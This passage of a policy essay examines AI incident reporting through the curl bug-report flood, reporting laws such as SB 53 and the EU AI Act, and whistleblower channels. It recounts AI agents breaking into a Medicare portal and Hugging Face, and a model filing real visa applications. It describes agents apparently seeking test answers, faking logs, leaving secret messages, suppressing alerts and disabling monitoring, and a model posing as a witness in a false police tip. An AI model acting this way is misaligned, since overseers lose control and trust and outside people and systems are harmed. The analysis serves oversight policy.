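News reports also rarely explain why an AI system failed. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) studies AI agents, which carry out tasks using tools such as web browsers. If an agent sends a user's private data to a stranger, the cause might be a malicious instruction hidden on a web page, a flaw in the agent's training, or a misunderstanding of the user's request. Investigators would need the agent's activity logs and written reasoning to tell these causes apart, and public databases usually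 contain neither.

Companies have that information but mostly don't share it. McGregor had hoped that companies and governments would build their own collections and exchange data, but wrote in June 2026 that this had not happened as hoped, and blames legal liability. A plaintiff's lawyer would want to find a frank internal account of how a product hurt someone. In March 2026 a jury ordered Meta and Google to pay damages in a case about social media addiction, and about 2,000 similar suits were pending.

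McGregor advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn the lessons into engineering requirements without increasing the company's liability. That could make each company's products safer, but it would leave other companies uninformed, as TWA's pilots were when United Airlines warned only its own crews about the approach to Dulles.

McGregor recommends that governments start with AI security incidents, because governments already have systems for collecting cybersecurity data and companies object less. This is probably the easiest place to start, but security reports would not cover rejected loan applicants or most families harmed by a chatbot. Loan refusals are also among the harms that public databases are most likely to miss.

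## Bug reports and tips written by AI

Security researchers warned that software could flood the FLARE-AI form with plausible reports. A similar flood had already reached curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet, with perhaps 30 billion installations. Its small team of maintainers publishes many of the reports it receives, so outsiders can follow what happened.

### Curl's false reports

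In 2019 curl started a "bug bounty" program, run through the company HackerOne, to pay people who found security flaws. Curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, told The Stack that the bounties had led to about 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and cost more than $100,000. Then AI made it easy to write a convincing report without finding anything. Curl received 86 reports in 2024 and 181 in 2025, according to *[Daniel's week] January 2, 2026* (2026), one of Stenberg's weekly emails. The share that described real vulnerabilities fell from about 15% to less than 5%.

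*Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) describes a May 2025 report of a supposed flaw in how curl handled HTTP/3, a web protocol. The report included a demonstration and output from a debugger, a tool for examining a program as it runs. But the supposedly faulty function did not exist in curl, and the debugger output was fake. Stenberg said he wasted far too much time on it.

In 2025, three or four of the security team's seven members worked on each report, each spending between half an hour and three hours on it. Even with only three members spending half an hour each, the year's 181 reports would have taken about 270 hours. Some members had only about three hours a week for curl.

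Stenberg first added a question to the form asking whether the reporter had used AI. People answered honestly for three or four reports, then stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. HackerOne lowered the reputation scores of people who sent bad reports, which also had little effect on anyone who opened a new account.

He also mocked them publicly, which worked to some degree. But as with UFO witnesses, a careful person reporting under their own name had more to lose from ridicule than someone with a disposable account.

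At the end of January 2026, curl stopped paying for reports and left HackerOne. Fewer reports arrived over the next two weeks, but some were still false, and Stenberg could not tell whether the drop came from ending the payments or changing the platform (Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] February 12, 2026*).

### Better reports, and more of them

Curl returned to HackerOne in March, and the reports were suddenly much better. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Stenberg wrote that 15% to 16% now described real vulnerabilities and that many more than before described ordinary bugs. Maintainers of 27 other projects told him in an informal poll that they saw the same trend. Curl had stopped paying for reports, but that could hardly have improved the ones sent to other projects. In Elektroniktidningen's *New problem*, Stenberg attributed the change mainly to better tools.

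The improvement created more work. By May, curl was receiving more than one report a day, according to *curl up 2026 summary* (2026). At that pace, the team would receive roughly 57 real vulnerabilities and more than 300 other reports in a year, compared with about 170 reports to reject in 2025. A real vulnerability also takes longer to handle than an obvious fake, because someone has to understand it, fix it and write a public advisory. Stenberg's October slides, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), put the work at hours to days per issue.

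The slides also quote an estimate by Contrast Security, which sells security software. An AI scan of one large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. If an engineer spent half an hour on each, the review would cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan. The company has an interest in making the problem look expensive, but even at five minutes per finding, the review would cost nearly 70 times as much as the scan.

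Curl's maintainers stopped accepting vulnerability reports in July. They feared a backlog when they reopened in August, but only seven reports arrived in the first week, one of them real, as Stenberg (2026) wrote in *[Daniel's week] August 8, 2026*. A flaw in curl stays in the code, so somebody can find it again after a pause. An AI incident office couldn't safely pause reporting in the same way, because an incident may happen only once and a company may delete the logs.

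The relief ended in October, when about ten reports a day arrived for several days and curl changed its rules. Since October 26, people have had to report flaws of low or medium severity publicly, where anyone can help assess them, and only high and critical flaws stay private. Stenberg (2026) conceded in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that attackers would get slightly longer to exploit the minor flaws, but the maintainers were close to their limit. More than 90% of recent submissions had quickly turned out to be below high severity, so most reports did not need secrecy.

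Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] December 5, 2026*, counted 19 confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for the next release. Anthropic's automated scanner had just sent 25 more findings, which the team put off until after that release.

The companies that run bug bounties are under similar pressure. Casey Ellis, who founded one of them, Bugcrowd, wrote in October that triage was "a mess across the board". In *Needle problem?*, Ellis (2026) estimated that good and bad submissions had both increased about tenfold, in queues designed never to miss a real flaw. If both increase equally, the share of real reports stays the same, but the same staff must read ten times as fast or miss some real flaws.

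### Style, origin and evidence

Stenberg used to recognize AI-written reports by their politeness, perfect English, bullet points and length. Even in 2025, these signs would have made a poor filter. He suspected that many people were misled by AI and then described the false flaw in their own words, so their reports looked human. Researchers using AI tools also sent curl hundreds of suspected defects that autumn, and many were real.

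By October 2026 the filter would have been useless, because all of the hundreds of reports from recent months involved AI to some extent. People still urged Stenberg to ignore such reports. He replied in *ignore the slop* (2026) that ignoring a real vulnerability because AI had found it would leave users exposed. That month curl fixed a flaw that could, in rare conditions, let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. A researcher at Anthropic had found it with the company's scanner. The maintainers rated it high severity. As of May, they had published no flaw that serious since October 2023.

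AI bug reports are now more reliable about what code does than about whether that behavior matters. In November Anthropic's scanner sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities. The maintainers confirmed five, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and three as not even bugs, and found one completely wrong. So 41 of the 45 reports identified real bugs, but most overstated their importance. Curl had recently raised its standard for calling a minor bug a vulnerability, which explains some of the disagreement. UFO witnesses often made the same kind of mistake when they described a light correctly but misidentified it.

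Maintainers have traditionally owed outside researchers a quick answer and public credit in return for rare insight and confidentiality. Filippo Valsorda, who used to lead the security team for the Go programming language, argues in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (2026) that the insight is no longer rare, since maintainers and attackers can both run the same models. This is a good argument about source code, but it doesn't apply to an engineer who saw a manager ignore a failed safety test, because nobody can get that information by running a model.

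### The false homicide tip

In July 2026 an Anthropic model submitted a false tip about an unsolved homicide through a Philadelphia police website. The model wrote "I may have information regarding this case" on the form, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). Anthropic and the police both confirmed the incident, as Viviani (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude AI model sends fake homicide tip to Philadelphia police*.

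Anthropic told the police on October 7, more than two months later, and said it would publish a report, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*. The police objected to the delay and to the model posing as a person who might know something (Landymore 2026, *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip*). The tip does not seem to have diverted police resources (Bonifacic 2026, *An Anthropic model submitted a false homicide tip to Philadelphia police*).

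The origin of this report mattered much more than the origin of a bug report. Curl's maintainers can run a demonstration, whoever wrote it, and see whether the program crashes. A detective usually can't test a tip that way, and its value depends on a person having seen or heard something. The wording would not have helped a detective judge this report either, since a nervous witness might begin with the same sentence.

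The delay could have been serious if detectives had been relying on the tip. A company that discovers such a submission can immediately send the recipient its exact text and the time it was submitted, and explain the cause later.

An AI incident office receives both kinds of report. It could ask people what they saw themselves and what an AI system told them or wrote for them. Curl's reporters had a reason to lie about using AI, because Stenberg was banning people for it. An office that promised not to reject a report because the person used AI would probably get more honest answers.

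### Letters about conscious chatbots

Some people write to researchers and AI companies because a chatbot has convinced them that it is conscious or has revealed a great discovery. Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, claimed in 2022 that the company's chatbot was conscious, but most people who write have no inside knowledge and can offer only their conversations as evidence.

A transcript in which a chatbot calls itself conscious is weak evidence that it is, because a model trained on human writing can produce that sentence whether or not it is true. But it may be excellent evidence of the output a customer received, and a recipient who files the whole report under "false claim" would lose that evidence.

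Suppose a man writes to a researcher that a chatbot has become conscious and has given him a new theory of gravity. It has told him to hide this from his family, and he has hardly slept for four days. The researcher could reply:

> Thank you for writing and for sending the conversation. I don't think it shows that the chatbot is conscious, because these systems can claim to be conscious whether or not they are. I can't confirm the theory either, and the chatbot's praise isn't a reason to trust it. I'm more worried that you have hardly slept and that the chatbot told you to keep this from your family. Please stop the conversation for now and talk to a relative or a doctor today. If you might hurt yourself or someone else, call emergency services. The advice to hide this may be a fault in the product. May I send the conversation to the company?

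The reply rejects the conclusion without accusing the man of lying. It doesn't promise to investigate the chatbot's mind, because that promise might encourage him to collect more evidence. It also asks permission before sharing a private conversation. If he seems to be in immediate danger, someone should try to get help without waiting for his answer.

Someone who is well and is only sending a theory needs a different reply. Curl's experience is a reason not to reject an idea just because a chatbot helped with it, but the recipient can ask for something checkable, such as a prediction that differs from those of existing theories. This makes the person with the theory responsible for supporting it and gives them a fair chance to show they are right.

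A busy office could use standard wording for the part of its reply about consciousness, as long as someone first reads the letter for signs of danger. It should also record the product, the version and the date. If 30 people wrote in one week after an update to report that the product had told them to hide things from their families, the company would have good reason to examine the update, even if all 30 were wrong about consciousness.

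### Whom each filter excludes

Filters that reduce false reports also exclude some people with real ones.

| Filter | False reports that still get through | Honest reporters it may exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Deposit | Those from people who can afford to lose it | People with little money or no suitable way to pay |
| Reputation score | Those from people with a good record or a new account | First-time reporters |
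| Required reproduction steps | Those with convincing but invented steps | Witnesses to something that happened once |
| Identity check | Those from people who are sincere but mistaken | Employees who fear retaliation |
| AI screening | Those that resemble good reports | People with unusual or badly written reports |

A commenter on Brockmeier's article suggested charging $10 per report and paying $20 for each bug accepted as real. A reporter would need at least an even chance of being right to break even on average. Over curl's first six years of bounties, 182 of 520 reports described a vulnerability or an ordinary bug, according to totals Stenberg posted as bagder. At that rate of 35%, reporters would have lost an average of $3 per report. Curl has so far avoided charging, partly because a fee would deter some people with real findings. A fee would be worse for AI incident reporting, because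 a bereaved family would have to pay to report a chatbot and an employee's payment could reveal their name.

Reputation scores suit people who report often. By late 2024 curl had paid 27 people for 69 vulnerabilities. Five of those people had found 44, and the other 22 had found one or two each. If curl had accepted reports only from people with at least three successes, it would have missed the 25 vulnerabilities found by those 22 people, and the five regulars could never have started. An employee who reports a dangerous AI system may do so only once in a career, which is too rarely to build up a score.

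Reproduction steps are the best test of a bug report, provided that the maintainers run them instead of reading the claimed output. AI has made the steps much easier to supply, so requiring them excludes fewer honest reporters than it once did. The requirement still suits repeatable failures better than single events. Someone refused a loan can't make the lender's system repeat the decision, so an office should ask for the refusal letter instead.

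An identity check would make bans harder to evade and might have stopped the Philadelphia tip. It would also deter a witness who was afraid of the killer. A confidential recipient like NASA could check a name and then remove it, but the reporter would have to trust NASA first.

AI screening is cheap and works well for some tasks. Even simple software could have checked whether the function in the false HTTP/3 report existed. Software is less reliable at deciding what matters, as the 45 findings from Anthropic's scanner showed. An office could let software group duplicates and suggest a reading order, but people should regularly examine a random sample of the reports it ranks lowest.

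Curl also limits how much one person can submit. In October it lowered the limit to two open proposed code changes per contributor, whether or not they use AI (Stenberg 2026, *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*). An incident office could put a similar limit on reports, with an exception for emergencies. People could evade it by opening several accounts, but honest first-time reporters would not have to pay, give their name or have a track record.

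## OpenAI's agent breaches of 2026 and the reporting laws

On September 10, 2026, OpenAI told the Australian government that one of its AI agents had broken into a Medicare website. The break-in had happened almost three months earlier, and OpenAI reported it by emailing a government address for security tips from the public. Australia had no dedicated AI safety law, and the AI reporting laws in California and the European Union would probably not have required the report either.

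### A true report in a public inbox

In November Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, gave parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the breach after a senator asked for them. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) builds a timeline from them.

Early on June 19, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. After failing to get non-public data from another health agency, it broke into the Medicare statistics portal run by Services Australia and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI's security staff had documented the event by August 12, after a review of billions of evaluation and training runs. They emailed Services Australia at 2:42 a.m. on September 10, mid-morning on September 9 in San Francisco.

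Cybersecurity staff at the agency found the email in a "daily sweep" of the inbox at 2:12 p.m. on September 11, almost 36 hours after it arrived. They began checking the flaw after the weekend and confirmed it on September 15. The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

| Stage | Approximate days | Who could have shortened it |
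|---|---|---|
| Break-in to OpenAI's internal record | 54 | OpenAI |
| Internal record to email | 29 | OpenAI |
| Email to first reading | 1.5 | Services Australia |
| First reading to confirmation | 3.5 | Services Australia |
| Confirmation to prime minister's office | 4 | Services Australia |

OpenAI accounts for 83 of the 92 days, or 90%. Counting only from August 12, when the company certainly knew, it accounts for 29 of 38 days, or 76%. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI took "way too long" to reveal the breach (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*), and his complaint is fair by either count.

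Each delay has a different remedy. A telephone call to a duty officer would have saved a day and a half. A rule that companies must notify victims within 72 hours of discovering a breach would have saved 26 days. But the longest delay came before OpenAI had found the break-in, so only better monitoring could have shortened it. A deadline that runs from discovery may even give a company a small reason not to look for breaches. OpenAI did look, and nothing in the timeline suggests that Services Australia had noticed the intrusion on its own.

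The wording of the email probably slowed the response too. OpenAI described a "security vulnerability" and wrote that it had found no evidence of access to patients' records or personal information. A vulnerability is a weakness that somebody might use, so staff reasonably checked that it existed before alarming a minister. But an agent had already used it. Staff could have told the national coordinator about an unconfirmed break-in on September 11 and continued checking. The FLARE-AI form starts with a question about whether harm has already happened, so using it might have separated reports of break-ins from reports of weaknesses on arrival.

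OpenAI later apologized and said it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its own investigation, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026). The delay left the government little time to prepare, and the documents show staff worrying that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready to.

### Hugging Face and California's threshold

The breach that drew the most attention happened in July, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. About 700 of its agents attacked Hugging Face over roughly two and a half days, according to a legal complaint described in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). They were apparently looking for the answers to the test, and they accessed five customer datasets. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports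 that Hugging Face stopped the attack days before OpenAI connected it to its own experiment.

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, requires developers of the most advanced AI models, known as frontier models, to report "critical safety incidents" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the office, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the breach "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The law covers four kinds of event:

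- someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behavior, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

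A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The agents injured nobody, and no public estimate of the damage is close to $1 billion, which rules out the first three kinds.

The fourth is a closer call. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exclusion covers only tests designed to elicit deception of the developer, and this one measured hacking skill. It is harder to say whether the deception demonstrated a materially increased risk of catastrophe, though hundreds of agents falsifying records while attacking an outside company is at least some evidence that it did. Snow's answer is defensible but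 not obvious from the text of the law.

A spokesperson for the office told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That makes sense when an AI company is the victim of an ordinary theft, but here the company's own agents were the attackers.

The reporting procedure is another obstacle. A report must include the date, a short description, whether the incident involved internal use of the model, and the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident. An engineer who wants to report a worrying event outside the definition can't give those reasons. Members of the public can also file reports, but the office is required to review only those from developers. From 2027 it must also send the legislature and governor an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed. If worrying events occur but none meets the threshold,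 the summary will look the same as one for a year in which nothing went wrong.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, said that his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the breach. Wiener has an obvious interest in saying so, but he is not the only legislator with concerns about SB 53. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

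California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16 under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. He alleged that the company had acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. No court has tested those numbers yet. If they are right, the public knew of at most about a third of the incidents, and California had to open an investigation to learn of the rest even though it has a reporting law.

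### Why OpenAI told the EU

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. Under Article 55 of the AI Act, developers of the most powerful of these models must report "serious incidents". An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

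Lawyers disagree about whether the breach qualified as a serious incident. Fischer and Presta consider it unclear, because the attack arguably caused none of the four harms that would qualify it. The Commission's guidelines include cybersecurity breaches, but they aren't binding. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, think that OpenAI did have to report the breach, although companies may not have to report future incidents. Hennis (2026) also considers the duty uncertain in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*.

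OpenAI had practical reasons to file anyway. Hugging Face had already made the attack public, so a report revealed little that regulators could not read elsewhere, and not filing could have broken the law if the AI Office read the definition broadly. OpenAI would have less reason to report an incident that only it knew about.

In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, said that the AI Office had sent requests for information about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of models. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews story, the office had judged the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. The requests to Anthropic concerned a model that had gained access to three outside organizations. Fischer and Presta say the office opened an investigation, which may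 overstate it, since Virkkunen spoke of requests for information. OpenAI's report gave officials something to question before anyone had settled whether the company was required to make it.

### Triggers and deadlines compared

Fischer and Presta write that New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use essentially the same definition as California but set a shorter deadline. Article 73 of the AI Act separately requires companies that provide "high-risk" systems, such as software for hiring or credit scoring, to report to national authorities instead of the AI Office.

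| Law | What companies must report | Deadline | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | January 1, 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Essentially the same | 72 hours | Start of 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Essentially the same | 72 hours | Start of 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incidents involving the most powerful general-purpose models | Without undue delay | August 2, 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |
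| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incidents involving high-risk systems | 15 days from awareness; 10 days for a death; 2 days for disrupted critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | August 2, 2026, in the Act as passed in 2024 |

The EU has since moved to postpone its rules for high-risk systems, so Article 73 may have little effect for some time. Article 73 is the only law in the table that could clearly cover unfair loan refusals, because it counts breaches of fundamental rights as serious incidents. But the lender's software supplier would first have to find out that the refusals were unlawful.

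The 72-hour deadlines, though much shorter than California's 15 days, would have made no difference to the Medicare or Hugging Face cases, because a deadline starts only if the event meets the law's definition. Fischer and Presta found that no breakout so far had clearly met the states' definition.

For events that do qualify, a short deadline means the first report will contain mistakes, so SB 53 lets a developer file an amended report when it learns more. OpenAI could have done the same informally in August by sending Services Australia a two-line warning and the details later.

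The state laws also cover only a small group of companies. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) criticize the RAISE Act for identifying frontier models by the money and computing power used to train them. In June, researchers at the University of Toronto demonstrated a worm, a program that spreads from one device to another, powered by AI models that anyone can download and run. Developers of such models usually can't see what people do with them, so they couldn't report an incident even if the law applied to them. Matias and Zhang would define risk by how independently a system acts, where people use it and which tools it controls, and would collect reports from everyone who supplies or deploys it.

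### The visa forms and the federal definitions

In October Anthropic disclosed that a model in testing had filed visa applications with the US government. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), the model was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a form. The copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said nobody had compromised its systems.

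No state law in the table would cover this, because it injured nobody and threatened no catastrophe. It does fit a definition in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which NIST, NSA and CISA published the same month. These federal agencies are responsible for technical standards, signals intelligence and the security of civilian networks, respectively. Their guidance is voluntary and refers to advanced AI as "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term.

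Under the guidance, a control incident is one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set, whether to define the task or to keep humans in charge. The visa case can be checked against each part:

- Uninstructed: neither Anthropic nor an attacker told the model to use the live site.
- Compromised a limit: the task was to fill out a practice copy. The guidance counts implicit limits, so it doesn't matter whether anyone had written "stay off the real site".
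- Significant: this is a judgment, but 20 filings with a government department would probably qualify.

A control incident doesn't have to harm an outsider, and it can happen during development, evaluation or ordinary use. The Medicare breach would also qualify, because OpenAI had asked the agent to research spending, not to break into anything. So would the attack on Hugging Face, because permission to hack inside a test didn't extend to hacking another company.

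If a web page had contained a hidden instruction to submit the real form, then under the guidance, the model's action would not count as the primary cause of a control incident, because an attacker would have directed it. Engineers would need to protect the model from hostile text. In the actual case, they had to find out why the model replaced a broken task with a real one.

The guidance defines a near miss as an event that did not become a control incident but presented a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one. If the model had filled out the live form and a network filter had blocked the submission, that would have been a near miss. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) instead counts near misses as a kind of incident, and notes that no definition was generally accepted as of July 2025. Keeping near misses separate from incidents, as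 the agencies do, makes it easier to set different deadlines for each.

The definitions leave companies a lot of discretion. The agencies advise each company to set its own criteria and severity scores, and list a common severity score as future work. Until one exists, two companies could record the same event differently, and comparing their totals would mean little. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) also lists unfinished work on sharing incident information and on dividing responsibility among developers, deployers and users.

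It is unclear whether the federal government requires companies to report incidents. A White House task force said in October that developers must immediately disclose them, and it put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a process. But Fischer and Presta found no federal law that clearly requires companies to report breakouts. Federal guidance could become binding through California law. The state's emergency office may accept a federal standard in place of SB 53's reporting rules if the standard is at least as strict. A developer that chose to follow the federal standard would then violate state law if it failed to meet it.

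### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026) is a policy brief by Zaheed Kara for a research organization that studies AI governance. It argues that the public learned of the recent incidents from companies, their victims, independent researchers and government evaluators, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting laws. Kara recommends that policymakers:

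1. extend mandatory reporting to near misses;
2. include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use;
3. require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses;
4. require more reliable ways of attributing agents' actions;
5. specify what data developers must preserve;
6. test safe harbor arrangements that encourage candid, early reports;
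7. require developers to plan how they will fix failures, check that they do it, and share the lessons across the industry.

The second would close the most obvious gap, because the Medicare, Hugging Face and visa cases all involved models in testing or internal use. The fourth would have helped Hugging Face, which could see an attack but could not tell whose agents were behind it.

The third responds to the limits of the Hugging Face inquiry. OpenAI let two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, investigate, though it had no duty to. According to Mission Local, their access covered only the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or how it had responded. They could therefore explain what the agents did but could not determine whether managers had ignored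 warnings.

Preserving data is harder when the subject of an investigation can tamper with the evidence, as the agents did when they faked logs. Matias and Zhang warn that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success at a task, can give models an incentive to mislead investigators. A rule about preserving data would need to cover records that agents cannot change. The federal guidance also recommends tamper-resistant logs.

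### How many near misses?

Kara's first recommendation would change a reporting office's work the most. The argument for it is that near misses are more common than disasters and can have the same causes. According to Hoefer, near misses can also show what nearly fails repeatedly, which a single accident does not. If an office had learned in the spring that a model had replaced a broken practice form with a real one, it could have warned other developers to block access to live sites during such tests.

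Requiring every near miss to be reported could produce more reports than a state office could afford to review. OpenAI's review covered billions of runs. If a narrow definition of a near miss caught one run in a million, every billion runs would produce 1,000 reports. A broader definition that caught one in 10,000 would produce 100,000. NASA spends about $24 on each aviation report, but an AI report may cost more because someone may have to read long technical logs. At $500 each, the narrow definition would cost $500,000 per billion runs and the broad one $50 million. A state office could afford the first but probably not the second. These rates are invented, and nobody has published real ones, so a legislature would be guessing at the cost of such a requirement.

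A broad definition would also create noise, even with unlimited money. Agents constantly try things that a filter blocks, and thousands of reports of these attempts could bury the few that matter. A company could exploit this by filing an embarrassing report among a thousand trivial ones. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, lists the triage of incident information among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks.

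The objection is strong against a rule that requires a separate report for every near miss, but much weaker against a narrower rule. A law could require a separate report only when a single remaining safeguard, or luck, prevented an agent from affecting people or systems outside the company. Developers could report other near misses as periodic totals by type. A blocked visa application would need its own report if the filter that stopped it was the last remaining safeguard, while an agent's attempt to run a forbidden command in a sealed test would only count toward the totals.

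Raw incident totals would make the company that searches hardest look the most dangerous, so developers should also report how many runs they reviewed and how they searched them.

### Reports as evidence against the company

Legal exposure is the harder objection. A candid report describes what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. Hoefer points out that this information would be as useful to a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor as to a safety engineer.

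California's lawsuit shows that the fear is reasonable. Bonta cited OpenAI's own report that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The state wants civil penalties and any profits from the alleged violations. OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. Bonta also accuses the company of misleading the public, so silence would not have been safe either, but a lawyer at another AI company might well conclude that a frank public report is dangerous.

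SB 53 gives companies only partial protection. It exempts their reports from the state's public records law, so a journalist can't request them. But its reporting rules don't bar the state from using a report against the company that filed it, and they allow the attorney general to pass reports to other agencies.

Even if near-miss reports were mandatory, developers would still be tempted to stay silent. Large developers can face penalties of up to $1 million per violation of SB 53, according to the law firm O'Melveny. If an unreported near miss had a 1% chance of being discovered, the expected penalty would be at most $10,000, far less than the cost of defending a lawsuit. Matias and Zhang make a similar criticism of the RAISE Act, which they say gives some actors an incentive to avoid reporting. Audits, preserved logs and employees who are free to speak would make discovery more likely.

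A safe harbor would make honest reporting less risky for companies. In 2024 IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggested protecting companies from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting system. If reporting a breach also cancelled liability for the breach itself, OpenAI could have escaped any claim by Hugging Face by reporting it. The aviation rule is a better model. The FAA can't use a pilot's report to NASA as evidence, but it can still act on what it learns elsewhere. Under a similar rule, Hugging Face could sue using its own records, and a court could still order OpenAI to produce its logs.

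Near misses are the easiest place to start protecting companies that report, because nobody has been harmed and so nobody loses a right to compensation. Lawmakers who would never excuse a company for hacking another might agree not to punish one that reports its agent nearly did so. The protection should depend on a prompt and complete report. Companies would have a reason to describe real incidents as near misses, so an independent reviewer would have to check a sample of the reports against the logs.

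A general duty could also help the companies that already disclose. According to Fischer and Presta, Google waited nearly two months to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside lab's test, and did so only after The Wall Street Journal asked for comment. A company that reports voluntarily can look worse than a rival that says nothing. That may be one reason OpenAI, after the Hugging Face breach, asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

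Kara proposes only a pilot for safe harbors, which is sensible because nobody knows how AI companies would respond. A state could offer the protection for near misses for a year and have auditors search a random sample of each company's runs from before and after the protection began. If companies reported a larger share of the near misses the auditors found after it began than before, the safe harbor would probably be part of the reason.

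## Whistleblower channels for AI company staff

If an AI company decides not to report an incident, the public may hear of it only from someone who works there. An engineer who finds that a model has faked its logs and that a manager has decided to carry on anyway can tell a regulator, a legislator, a journalist or someone else inside the company. The law protects some of these disclosures much better than others.

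### OpenAI's exit agreements and the right to warn

When the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that he risked losing nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing. William Saunders, who had resigned from OpenAI that February, told a Senate hearing that the agreement also forbade people to say they had signed it (quoted in San Francisco Public Press, *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*). Outsiders therefore couldn't tell whether former employees were silent because nothing was wrong or because speaking would cost them money. OpenAI backed down after the press reported on the agreements.

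In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws were little help, because those laws mostly cover illegal conduct and many of the risks they feared weren't illegal. They asked AI companies to promise four things:

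- no agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and no withholding of vested pay to punish it;
- an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body;
- tolerance of public criticism by staff, as long as trade secrets stay protected;
- no retaliation against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

Companies have the most reason to resist the last promise, because it would let the employee decide when the other routes had failed. California later put parts of the first two promises into law, but not the last.

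### What California protects

For someone employed in California, the four routes offer roughly the following protection.

| Route | What the law protects | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the company | Reports of lawbreaking by any employee; reports of catastrophic danger by some safety staff | Warnings of smaller dangers that break no law |
| Regulator or prosecutor | The same | The same |
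| Legislators | Reports of lawbreaking to a public body that is holding an investigation, hearing or inquiry | Warnings of dangers that break no law |
| Press | Nothing specific to AI | Confidential information about risks |

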